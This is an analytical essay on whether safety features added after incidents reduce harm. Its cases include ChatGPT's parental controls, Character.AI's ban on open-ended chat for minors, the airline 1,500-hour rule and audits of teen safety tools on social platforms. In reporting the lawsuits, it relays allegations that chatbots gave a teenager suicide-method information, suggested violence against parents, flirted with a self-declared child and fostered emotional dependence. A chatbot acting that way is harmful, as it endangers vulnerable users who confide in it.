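# Do safety features added after incidents reduce harm, or mainly protect reputations?

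## What the question means and what would answer it

An incident-driven safety feature is a change a company makes to a product or practice in response to one or more publicised harms. The parental controls in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are a recent example. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their complaint describes months of conversations about suicide between their son and the chatbot (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). Just under five weeks after the suit, OpenAI launched controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, limit some content and receive an alert about signs of acute distress (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

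People disagreed about why the controls appeared. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, dismissed the company's plans as "vague promises and public relations" in a statement Quartz carried. OpenAI said its work on users in distress was already under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Both could be right, since a lawsuit can speed up existing work. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the suit, OpenAI wrote that it had meant to wait for its next major update before saying more, but that recent cases weighed on it.

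The two sides also disagree about ChatGPT's role in the death. The parents allege that it gave their son information about suicide methods, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and said the chatbot had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex (2025). A court ruling for either side would not establish whether the new controls make teenagers safer.

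Harm here means damage to people, such as deaths, injuries and assaults, and net harm also counts any new harm the safeguard causes. A substantive safeguard lowers net harm compared with what would have happened without it. A performative safeguard improves how a company looks while leaving net harm about the same or worse. Reputational risk is the expected cost to a company of lost trust, including lost users, lawsuits and new regulation. That cost is still growing for OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against the company on one day in October 2026.

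### Motive and effect

"Performative" is defined here by a feature's results, so it isn't an accusation of bad faith, though it may sound like one. A team that sincerely wants to prevent harm can build a feature that only makes its employer look better, and a feature built for cynical reasons can happen to save lives. Why a feature was built and whether it reduces harm therefore need separate answers.

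Researchers have studied what happened when American civil rights law put outside pressure on employers. According to the review essay *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman argued in a 2016 book that many employers adopted practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. Yet in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin found that federal compliance reviews, in which officials examine an employer's practices, helped move women and Black people into management. An employer that changed its routines only to satisfy the reviewers would still have reduced the harm.

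*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) gives hospital education programmes as an example of a safeguard that was meant to protect people and did. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, credits them with most of a steep fall in abductions of newborn babies.

| | Harm fell | Harm did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: reduce harm** | Hospital education programmes against infant abduction | An invented case: a company builds a distress alert in earnest, but few families switch it on |
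| **Aim: protect the company** | An employer changes its routines to satisfy federal reviewers, and more women and Black people become managers | An employer sets up a complaints procedure as a legal shield, and discrimination continues |

The aims in the bottom row are partly guesswork, as claims about aims usually are. Kalev and Dobbin had data on who became a manager, and no one can tell from that what an executive wanted. The columns are easier to check than the rows and matter more to anyone at risk.

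### How reputational pressure can produce real safety

A safety feature can both reduce harm and protect a company's reputation, though the question presents these as alternatives. Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $500 million in lost users, settlements and new rules. Its reputational risk is $10 million a year. A fix that halves the chance of the incident is worth $5 million a year to the company, even if its managers care only about its reputation.

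Suppose the company could instead add a conspicuous feature that leaves the chance of an incident at 2% but cuts its cost by 60%, because jurors and journalists see that the company acted. That is worth $6 million a year. If the two options cost the same, a company that cares only about its reputation will choose the conspicuous one. But if regulators, courts and the press can tell that the feature does nothing, it loses most of its $6 million value and the real fix becomes the better purchase.

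Some hospitals fasten radio tags to babies' ankles, and an alarm sounds if a tagged baby passes the ward door. Schneier thinks the tags mainly reassure mothers, but he adds that they also protect the hospital in court, where abduction statistics would be less persuasive than a weeping parent. So a safeguard can help a defendant in a lawsuit because it is visible. The type of pressure seems to matter, too. Kalev and Dobbin found that compliance reviews had stronger and more lasting effects than lawsuits. They point out that the two work differently, since reviews change an organisation's routines while lawsuits create a disincentive to discriminate. They studied employment, so the finding is only suggestive for product safety, but it is a reason not to treat all outside pressure as equal.

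### Ceremony, compliance and theatre

Sociologists have long suspected that organisations adopt measures for show. In the classic statement of this idea, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and firms maintain so many offices, programmes and procedures that have little to do with their daily work. Their explanation, which does not accuse anyone of lying, begins with shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whatever the effect on the work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and a better chance of survival, "independent of the immediate efficacy" of what it has adopted.

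When the adopted procedures get in the way of the work or contradict one another, strict enforcement would put the mismatch on record. Organisations therefore tend to let the formal structure and the work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals then become vague, inspection becomes a ritual, and data on results are no longer visible. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

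They expected ceremony to thrive where outsiders struggle to judge the output, and efficiency to matter more where customers can judge it. That fits the arithmetic above. They also expected organisations in the same industry to become more alike on paper. Axios noted that Character.AI, another chatbot company blamed for teenagers' suicides, had introduced similar parental controls in March 2025. The resemblance may mean that both companies found something that works, or only that the public now expects parental controls from a chatbot company.

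Meyer and Rowan judged ceremony less harshly than many who cite them. They wrote that the confidence it generates is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best in a muddled situation. They took no position on whether such organisations serve society well overall.

Edelman applied this reasoning to law. In her 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), she examined how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. She identified three properties of a law that leave organisations to work out for themselves what compliance means: ambiguous terms, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers created new offices and positions, and responses that survived legal challenge were likely to spread to other employers.

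In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors examined grievance procedures, the internal channels through which employees complain of discrimination. Employers saw these procedures as protection from liability, regardless of how well they reduced discrimination. Courts could then come to accept that having a procedure was evidence of reasonable effort by the employer. When they did, employers had helped set the standard by which they were judged. Some courts held employers liable anyway. Courts could also come to accept a safety feature as evidence of reasonable effort if it becomes customary across an industry before anyone has measured its effect.

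Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between an organisation's rules and what its people do, as when a company promises that trained staff will review every alert but hires nobody. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what people do and what results, as when staff review every alert on time but just as many teenagers come to harm. An auditor who checks only whether staff follow the policy would find no problem in the second case. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential form, as organisations face growing pressure to practise what they announce. Its consequences include increasingly complicated internal structures, permanent reform, and the diversion of resources from the original goal.

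A gap of either type is poor evidence of motive. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some did it on purpose, while in others the gap emerged from uncoordinated local decisions.

Schneier's term "security theatre" describes a similar idea from the public's perspective, referring to measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. Schneier argues that such measures arise because frightened people want something done and leaders want to be seen doing it. These measures are often designed around the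 details of the last attack.

But he does not think theatre is always a waste. In the 2007 essay he judged that tamper-resistant packaging for medicines, introduced after a series of publicised poisonings, was largely theatre, because a poisoner could use a syringe or reseal the pack. This was his opinion of how the packaging works, and he did not measure poisonings. He still saw some value in it, because the public's fear far exceeded the danger and the seals brought the two closer together. Such reassurance is a benefit, but a separate one from reducing harm, and it becomes dangerous when people relax about a risk that remains high.

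### Five links between a feature and less harm

These theories describe ways for a safeguard to fail. To find out whether a particular one has failed, it helps to break its promise into a chain of five claims, all of which must hold:

1. The feature exists. The company has released it to the users it named.
2. It works as described. A filter blocks what it should block, and an alert goes out when it should.
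3. It reaches the people at risk, who may differ from the people who adopt it.
4. It prevents the harmful event. Someone receives the alert, acts on it, and the action helps.
5. It lowers total harm, after any harm that it moves elsewhere or creates.

Policy–practice decoupling appears near the top of this list, where the company announced a feature but did not build or staff it. If everything runs as planned but the harm continues, as in the cases further down, the problem is means–ends decoupling.

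Because the links depend on one another, their success rates multiply. Take an alert that warns parents when a chatbot detects that their child is in crisis, and suppose that 1,000 of the chatbot's teenage users go through a crisis in a year (all of these figures are invented). If 40% of families have enrolled, the alert can cover 400 crises. If the software detects half of those, parents receive 200 alerts. If parents act in time on half of the alerts, help arrives in 100 cases:

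0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10

So the feature reaches 10% of crises, and prevents fewer than that unless the help always works. Each of the three rates sounds respectable when a company reports it alone, but if any one of them were zero, their product would be zero.

In this calculation, a perfect detector would raise the share from 10% to 20%, and so would doubling enrolment to 80%. If enrolment stayed at 40%, better engineering could not raise the share above 40%.

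Even 10% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that crises are spread evenly across families. ChatGPT's controls, for instance, take effect only when a parent and teenager both agree to link their accounts. If the teenagers who agree are mostly those who already confide in their parents, the enrolled 40% of families might account for only 20% of crises, and the alert would reach 5% of all crises.

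### What to count

Outcome data are counts or rates of the harm itself, such as deaths, injuries or assaults. An intermediate measure counts something else in place of the harm, such as compliant model responses, alerts sent or features launched. For example, OpenAI's statement on the day of the Raine suit said that its new model, GPT-5, gave "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than the earlier GPT-4o. That is evidence about the second link, whether the safeguard works as described, but it does not show how many people came to less harm as a result.

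Companies have a fair reason to use intermediate measures, because serious harms are often too rare to count. Schneier reports about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births. At that rate, a hospital with 4,000 births a year would expect one abduction in roughly 94 years. If it fitted newborns with ankle tags and then had no abductions for a decade, it would have learned almost nothing about whether the tags work. Outcome data for rare harms have to come from many sites or many years, and until those data exist, evaluators have to rely on intermediate measures.

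Even with plentiful outcome data, evaluators would have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the feature, because nobody can observe that counterfactual. Simply comparing harm before and after the feature was added can mislead, as the ankle tags show. Abductions fell steeply across the country, so a hospital supplier could truthfully say that they were rarer after the tags arrived. But according to Schneier, most of that fall would have happened without the tags, because of the education programmes.

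Displacement means that harm moves to another product, place or method after a feature blocks it in one. Schneier argued in a 2009 essay that screening shoes and confiscating liquids at airports achieves little if attackers can hide a solid explosive elsewhere on the body or bomb a shopping mall instead. Teenagers in distress can also go elsewhere. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 crises above would have ended in serious injury and that the alert prevents five of those injuries. Suppose also that some teenagers who don't want a parent alerted switch to a chatbot with no safeguards, and that five more of them are seriously injured as a result. The first company could report five fewer injuries among its users, but hospitals would treat as many injured teenagers as before.

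## Match the feature to the cause of the incident

A safety feature can prevent a repeat of an incident only if it acts on something that helped cause it, so an assessment starts with a written statement of the cause. Hospital teams that review serious incidents often use a set form, which says that a condition made an event more likely and the event led to harm. "The nurse made a mistake" doesn't fit this form because it names no condition that anyone could change. A better statement is "Two drugs with near-identical labels sat in the same drawer, which made a mix-up more likely." The assessor can then ask whether the incident could still have happened without the condition that the new feature removes.

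Most incidents have several causes, and a company may choose to address the one that is cheapest to fix or most visible. Even a feature that addresses the right cause may do little if it works only when somebody notices it and responds.

### Why some fixes rank above others

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses five levels. Take a factory where workers breathe in a toxic solvent. From the top of the hierarchy down, the owner can:

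1. stop using the solvent (elimination);
2. switch to a milder one (substitution);
3. enclose the machine and extract the fumes (engineering controls);
4. train the workers and shorten their shifts (administrative controls);
5. hand out respirators (personal protective equipment).

The measures at the top protect workers even when they are tired, new or careless, while those at the bottom depend on people doing the right thing every day.

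Hospitals use a similar scheme called the action hierarchy, which grew out of patient-safety work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its stronger actions include changes to the building and forcing functions, which make the wrong action impossible or the safe one automatic, such as a connector that will not fit the wrong tube. Checklists, extra staff and many software changes are intermediate. Warnings, double checks, new policies and ordinary training are weaker. A parental alert like ChatGPT's belongs towards the weak end because it does nothing until someone reads it and acts. Several of the best-documented successes in other industries were instead built into the product.

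Some evidence supports ranking alerts low. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on prescribing software in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, often with good reason. A forcing function can work better. In a randomised trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010, clinicians who met a near-total block on prescribing two interacting drugs together dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% for clinicians without the block. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients.

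Those studies counted prescribing decisions. Few studies have compared injury counts for fixes from different levels applied to the same hazard, so the ranking is based mostly on engineering logic and expert judgement. It is a reasonable starting assumption, but measurements could show that it is wrong.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The victims' families campaigned for tougher standards, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that raised the requirements for first officers, the pilots who are second in command. Previously, they had needed only a commercial licence, which takes about 250 flight hours. Since 2013 they have needed an airline transport licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours, although military pilots and graduates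 of approved aviation courses can qualify with fewer.

The Colgan captain had 3,379 flight hours and the first officer had 2,244, so the 1,500-hour rule would not have disqualified either of them.

The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the captain's response to a stall warning. He pulled the control column back when he needed to lower the nose. He also pulled against the aircraft's forcing function, a device that pushes the nose down in a stall. The board also cited the crew's failure to monitor their airspeed, their conversation about unrelated matters, the captain's poor management of the flight, and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. It made recommendations on stall training and pilots' records, among other things, but did not ask for a 1,500-hour minimum.

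Later research gave the rule little support. The Federal Aviation Administration could not find a quantifiable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. The Pilot Source Studies, a series of academic projects, followed newly hired pilots through training at regional airlines. Total flight hours predicted their success poorly, and the type of earlier training predicted it better. However, some of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots, and success in training is only an intermediate measure of safety.

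The rule's defenders, who include the largest American pilots' union and many of the victims' families, point out that Colgan hired the captain in 2005 with only 618 hours. Under today's rule, he would have had to gain more experience before joining an airline. But he had gained nearly 2,800 more hours by the time of the crash and still reacted wrongly. Defenders also note that no US passenger airline had another crash on that scale for almost 16 years. However, the same law led to better stall training and new limits on pilots' working hours, so the safety record can't show which of these changes helped.

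Stall training matched the cause of the crash far more closely than the hours requirement did, even though training ranks low in both hierarchies. A feature's rank and its match to the cause therefore have to be checked separately.

### Character.AI's changes for minors

Character.AI lets people create AI characters and talk to them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide minutes after an exchange with one of its chatbots, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Two Texas families later sued too, alleging, among other things, that a chatbot had told a young user that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

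These lawsuits point to at least two possible causes. One is content, when a chatbot produces messages that encourage self-harm, violence or sex. The other is attachment, when a teenager comes to depend on a simulated relationship, whatever any single message contains. A perfect filter would remove only the first. The company came close to conceding this when it ended open-ended chat for minors. Its statement, carried by SiliconANGLE (2025), cited concern about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

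The company's measures moved up the hierarchy over about a year:

| Change | What it acts on | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and a separate model for under-18s, from late 2024 | Content | Middle: an engineering control that works without the user's help but can miss things |
| Usage reports for parents, March 2025 | Parents' knowledge | Low: a parent must read them and step in |
| Two-hour daily limit, from late October 2025 | Length of exposure | Middle: software enforces it, but the hazard remains |
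| End of open-ended chat for under-18s, by 25 November 2025 | Attachment and content | Top: elimination, for users whom the company identifies as minors |
| Stories, November 2025 | What teenagers do instead | High: substitution, if the new product is milder |

Parents would struggle to spot attachment even if they read every report. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. Parents raised sexual content as a risk in 47% of their posts, compared with 6% of teenagers' posts. Teenagers most often raised attachment and dependence, in 19% of their posts. The researchers argue that a parent can notice hours of late-night use or an explicit message, but venting about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation. Only 139 of the posts came from parenting forums, and people who post on Reddit may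 not be typical.

The two-hour limit was loose for most people. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites a company figure that Character.AI's users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the site. If teenagers resembled other users, the limit would have affected only those who used the site most, though they may well have been the ones at greatest risk. The company planned to lower the limit in stages until the ban took effect.

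Ending open-ended chat was a much stronger measure, as some of the company's opponents said, and its place in the hierarchy doesn't depend on the company's motive. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, was less generous about the motive, saying in BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* that it had taken sustained pressure from the media and politicians.

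Stories replaced conversation with visual tales in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. If attachment caused the incident, this is a sensible substitute, since the teenager no longer has a character to confide in. Stories does less to address harm from content. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (January 2026) alleges that it shows minors explicit relationships and violence.

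### Age checks, evasion and what happened next

The ban removes the hazard only for minors whom the company recognises as minors. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, none of the four companion services it examined, including Character.AI, had robust age checks from July to September 2025, in the months before the ban. They relied on app store ratings or on what users declared when they signed up.

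With the ban, Character.AI announced an age-check system combining its own tools with those of Persona, an identity verification firm, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Garcia called the plan meaningless unless the company explained how it would work. Kentucky's complaint, filed about six weeks after the ban took effect, alleges that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. No court had ruled on that allegation at the time, and the company said it would keep defending its technology and its commitment to safety, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). In Australia, age checks arrived only in early 2026, according to eSafety.

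Nobody outside the company can say how many minors got past the age checks. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that about 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million US accounts belonged to registered minors in November 2026. Those accounts may have been dormant or used only for Stories, and the figure leaves out children who registered as adults. Blake and colleagues found that half of the 4,172 people who introduced themselves on the company's official Discord server gave their age as 13 to 17. The server is a chat forum for the keenest users, so they are not a fair sample of all users. Still, the gap between a tenth of accounts and half of this group is a reason to test the age checks before crediting the ban with protecting most teenagers.

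No one appears to have published outcome data on the ban, such as counts of suicides, self-injury or hospital visits among Character.AI's young users before and after November 2025. The closest thing to a baseline is a figure from eSafety. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI received 642 user reports worldwide about self-harm material that it confirmed as breaches of its rules. A matching count for a later quarter would be useful, but it would measure content on the service rather than harm to users, and it would not include reports from teenagers who had left.

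The ban also took away something some teenagers valued. Among the under-18s whom Blake and colleagues studied, 59% had created at least one character. Some used the characters for comfort, others to explore their identity or practise fiction, and a few credited the site with improving their writing. In the Reddit posts, 27% of teenagers' posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit, compared with 5% of parents' posts. These are users' own accounts, and neither group of researchers measured whether the teenagers were better off. If teenagers were attached enough to justify the ban, ending their access abruptly was also risky. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, said in a statement to Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent.

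The company kept adding measures lower in the hierarchy. In 2026 it outlined better access to mental health resources, closer monitoring of conversations and a way for users to block one another, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's court filings describe legal costs as only a contributing factor and the business as unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy therefore does not show that the lawsuits, or the loss of its teenage users, killed the business.

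In early December a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. A bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), under-18 accounts and their data will not pass to the buyer, which says it will maintain the platform's safety standards. Like the ban, the exclusion of under-18 accounts can cover only the minors Character.ai knows about.

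Removing a hazard from software is also easier to reverse than removing one from a factory. A new owner of Character.AI could restore open-ended chat for teenagers by changing the software, whereas a factory owner who scrapped a dangerous machine would have to buy another to bring the hazard back. Hong reported that forty-two attorneys general had objected to the sale, arguing in part that the platform could not lawfully change hands without the safeguards that state laws require. If they are right, the ban's survival depends more on enforcement than on the buyer's intentions.

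### The pull of the last visible incident

Companies often fix the exact thing that made the news. A partial explanation is the availability heuristic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1973 term for people's habit of judging an event likelier when examples come easily to mind. A publicised death comes to mind more easily than the unseen deaths that a different fix would have prevented. Companies also gain from being seen to act, and outsiders most easily recognise a response that resembles the publicised case.

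Character.AI, for example, took down individual chatbots after journalists reported on them. In 2024 journalists found characters on the site that impersonated two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell. In 2025 they found one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child. The site hosted more than 10 million characters, most of which no journalist would ever examine, and anyone could create more.

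Basing a safety feature on the last incident is reasonable when that incident reveals a fault that many other people are exposed to. The Colgan crash revealed such a fault in stall training, because pilots at other airlines had also had little practice recovering from a full stall. The deaths linked to Character.AI may have revealed one in open-ended chat. Matt Navarra, a social media commentator, told BBC News that the problem was the way chatbots mimic real relationships, not "content slips". If he is right, the fault was in the product's basic design, and removing characters one at a time could not have fixed it.

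The same reasoning casts doubt on the company's age cutoff. It ended open-ended chat for the known victims' age group but kept it for adults. Adolescents seem more vulnerable because, as Berkane and colleagues note, they are more sensitive to social feedback and their emotional control is still developing. But Jain told Bloomberg Government that adults had also proved susceptible to manipulation built into these products, and she expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern adults.

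## Test whether the feature works as described and is used

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors addressed a likely cause of harm, but it could protect only the teenagers the company's age checks identified as minors. Nobody can judge a weakness like that from an announcement, so someone has to open an account and test the feature.

### How an outsider runs a test

A tester starts by collecting the company's promises. For *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2025) went through 352 press releases and safety blog posts from four social media platforms. Many promises are too vague to test. Lexie Matsumoto, a graduate student at New York University (NYU) who worked on one of the audits below, complained to the New York Times about phrases such as "We make it difficult" with no description of the measure. The Star carried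 the article as *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026).

A tester can check a promise such as "Adults cannot message teenagers who don't follow them" by opening one account with a teenager's birthdate and another with an adult's, keeping the default settings, and sending a message from the adult's account to the teenager's. If the app blocks it, the tester tries other routes, such as replying to something the teenager has posted. Testers usually play three roles: a teenager using the app normally, a teenager trying to get round the feature, and an adult with bad intentions. They decide what counts as passing before they start, so that the results can't influence the decision, and they record their screens so that the company can check what happened. They repeat the tests some months later, because companies change their software without telling anyone.

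The number of attempts testers need depends on the claim being tested. One delivered message disproves a claim that messages cannot get through, but showing that a filter works takes more attempts. A filter that blocks 20 abusive messages out of 20 may still miss as many as 14% of such messages, since a filter with that miss rate would block all 20 about one time in 20.

A feature that works may be hard to find, and a teenager who finds it may leave it off. Test accounts show whether a feature works and give a fair idea of whether a child could find it. Usually only the company knows how many people have switched it on.

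### Instagram's teen safety tools, 2025

In September 2024, Meta launched Instagram Teen Accounts, which give teenagers private profiles and stricter messaging and content settings by default. The launch followed years of lawsuits and whistleblower disclosures, and came just before a congressional hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would hold platforms responsible for harmful design.

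A year later, the American children's advocacy group Fairplay and other critics published the results of a systematic test in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. The other critics included the Molly Rose Foundation, researchers from NYU and Northeastern University, a group of bereaved parents, and Arturo Béjar, who once ran safety engineering at Facebook and later became a whistleblower.

They started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements. They dropped four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could have tested only by uploading harmful material, which left 47. Béjar ran a first round of tests in March 2025, and the university researchers ran a second with him in June and July. They tried each account when it was new and again after two weeks.

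| Rating | Rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Gone, or easy to get round by accident or in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works, but only reduces harm, protects only the individual user, or needs switching on | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Works, prevents harm, benefits the wider community and is on by default | 8 (17%) |

All eight tools for limiting sensitive content got a red rating. For example, Instagram blocked certain searches about self-harm, but a typo or a half-typed phrase brought up accounts that promoted it. The testers couldn't find the "Take a Break" reminder in the settings, and the promised late-night nudges never appeared. The tools that worked included Quiet Mode, which mutes notifications overnight, and a default that stops people from tagging teenagers who don't follow them.

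In March, testers found that an adult could still open a private chat with a teenager who didn't follow them by replying to the teenager's Story, a temporary post. Meta had announced an end to such chats four years earlier. A second round of tests found that Meta had closed the gap by the summer, but the chats started in March were still there, and Meta had sent the teenage account no warning about them.

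Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta said that teenagers in Teen Accounts had seen less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It also said that its filter for offensive words covers only message requests and was never meant to cover every message. That is a fair correction about messages, but Meta had also promised to filter teenagers' comments, and the testers' abusive comments got through.

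The 64% figure is less reliable than the individual findings behind it. Meta's list consisted of press releases, and the company had announced some protections more than once. Three of the eight sensitive-content tools were search restrictions from different years, and misspellings got around all three, so one flaw counted as three failures.

### Four platforms, 2026

In June 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, which NYU and Northeastern run jointly, published a larger audit called *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Its researchers tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between December 2025 and June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. They asked whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it, as they explain in a summary for the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*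 page.

Only 35 features passed both tests. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* divides the 51 failures into three types. It classes nine features as missing because the researchers could not trigger them. It classes 34 as broken because they defeated their own purpose or users could easily get round them, and 12 of those were also buried in the settings. The other eight worked but were buried.

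| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

The failure rates come from Duffy's CNN report, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, and the counts are calculated from them. A chart on Northeastern's site gives 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but those figures would bring the total to 50.

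On Snapchat, an adult account could find and message a child's account. TikTok suggested more material about eating disorders to a teenage account that had searched for it. None of the anti-bullying tools worked on any platform, and only about a third of the tools against compulsive use did. Reminders to take a break generally had a dismiss button.

The features that passed included Instagram's private-by-default setting for minors, YouTube's restrictions on dangerous searches, and TikTok's separate version for children under 13, which has no search or messaging. Laura Edelson, who led the research, concluded that safe defaults work well, and so does removing a risky service for the youngest users. Both conclusions are consistent with the hierarchy of controls.

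But passing a test shows only that a feature does what the testers checked. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) examined the videos in TikTok's under-13 version and found that 83% of those on the main feed were not directed at children, and that a few were inappropriate. Removing messaging still protects children from strangers, whatever videos they see.

New York Times reporters repeated many of the tests. Nearly a month after the researchers alerted Snapchat's owner, Snap, the reporters could still send friend requests from adult accounts to teenagers they didn't know. TikTok had done better, removing the harmful search suggestions by late June, but after a few searches about dieting, the reporter's teenage account still filled up with posts that celebrated not eating.

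### Was the scoring too strict?

The companies disputed much of this. Snap said the researchers had deliberately tried to bypass protections in ways that typical users don't. That objection is reasonable when a teenager misspells a search term on purpose. It is weaker for messages from adults, because a safeguard against predators has to withstand people who behave like predators, and typing a username into a search box is an ordinary way to find someone.

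When the testers posted bullying comments, Instagram did not show its prompt to reconsider. Meta told CNN that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. If so, the software worked as designed, but children who bully a classmate may well follow that classmate, so the prompt would not appear in many of the cases that parents worry about. The researchers also objected that an adult can write freely to a teenager who has messaged first, while Meta regards the first message as a sign that the teenager wants to talk. In both disputes, the two sides agree about what the app did but not about what Meta had promised. Engadget had to withdraw a statement in *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* that an Instagram contact restriction was failing, because the researchers accepted that it worked as intended.

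Meta may also be right about some of the missing features. A warning screen for sensitive posts can't appear if no sensitive post does.

One way to test whether the scoring was too strict is to relax it. If the eight features whose only fault was being hard to find count as passes, the number of passes rises from 35 to 43, exactly half of the features. If all nine missing features also work, and the testers never met the right conditions to see them, there are 52 passes, or 60%. The other 34 features, or 40%, would still be broken by the researchers' standard. In the 2025 test, counting every yellow tool as a pass would raise the pass rate from 17% to 36%, but the other 64% would still be red.

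The red rating is questionable, though, because "ineffective" in these audits means easy to get past. A filter that a determined teenager can beat in three minutes may still protect one who isn't trying to beat it, so some of the features that failed probably prevent some harm.

The Heat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns against technology companies over child safety, also supported both audits. Fairplay and its partners were lobbying for the Kids Online Safety Act and used their results to argue for it, although the university researchers did not help write the passages on legislation. Campaigners have a motive to find failures, but anyone with two phones can repeat this kind of test, and the New York Times got similar results when it did. The campaigners' motive matters more for judgement calls, such as how deep in the settings a feature must be to count as buried.

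### How many people switch it on

The 2026 audit left out parental controls. In their defence, Meta and YouTube pointed out that a teenager can't dismiss a time limit that a parent has set. The strength of this defence depends on how many parents set one.

The Independent noted that Meta had not disclosed what share of parents use its controls. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, and that fewer than 10% of the parents involved had changed any settings. The same month, Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. These figures are several years old and may have risen.

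Default restrictions are used far more than supervision. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in Teen Accounts had kept the built-in restrictions. They needed a parent's permission to loosen them, and the figure leaves out teenagers who had signed up as adults, but the difference from supervision is still very large.

YouTube responded to the 2026 audit by saying that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence in their child's safety. The survey covered only parents who had used the tools, so the figure doesn't measure how many families use them.

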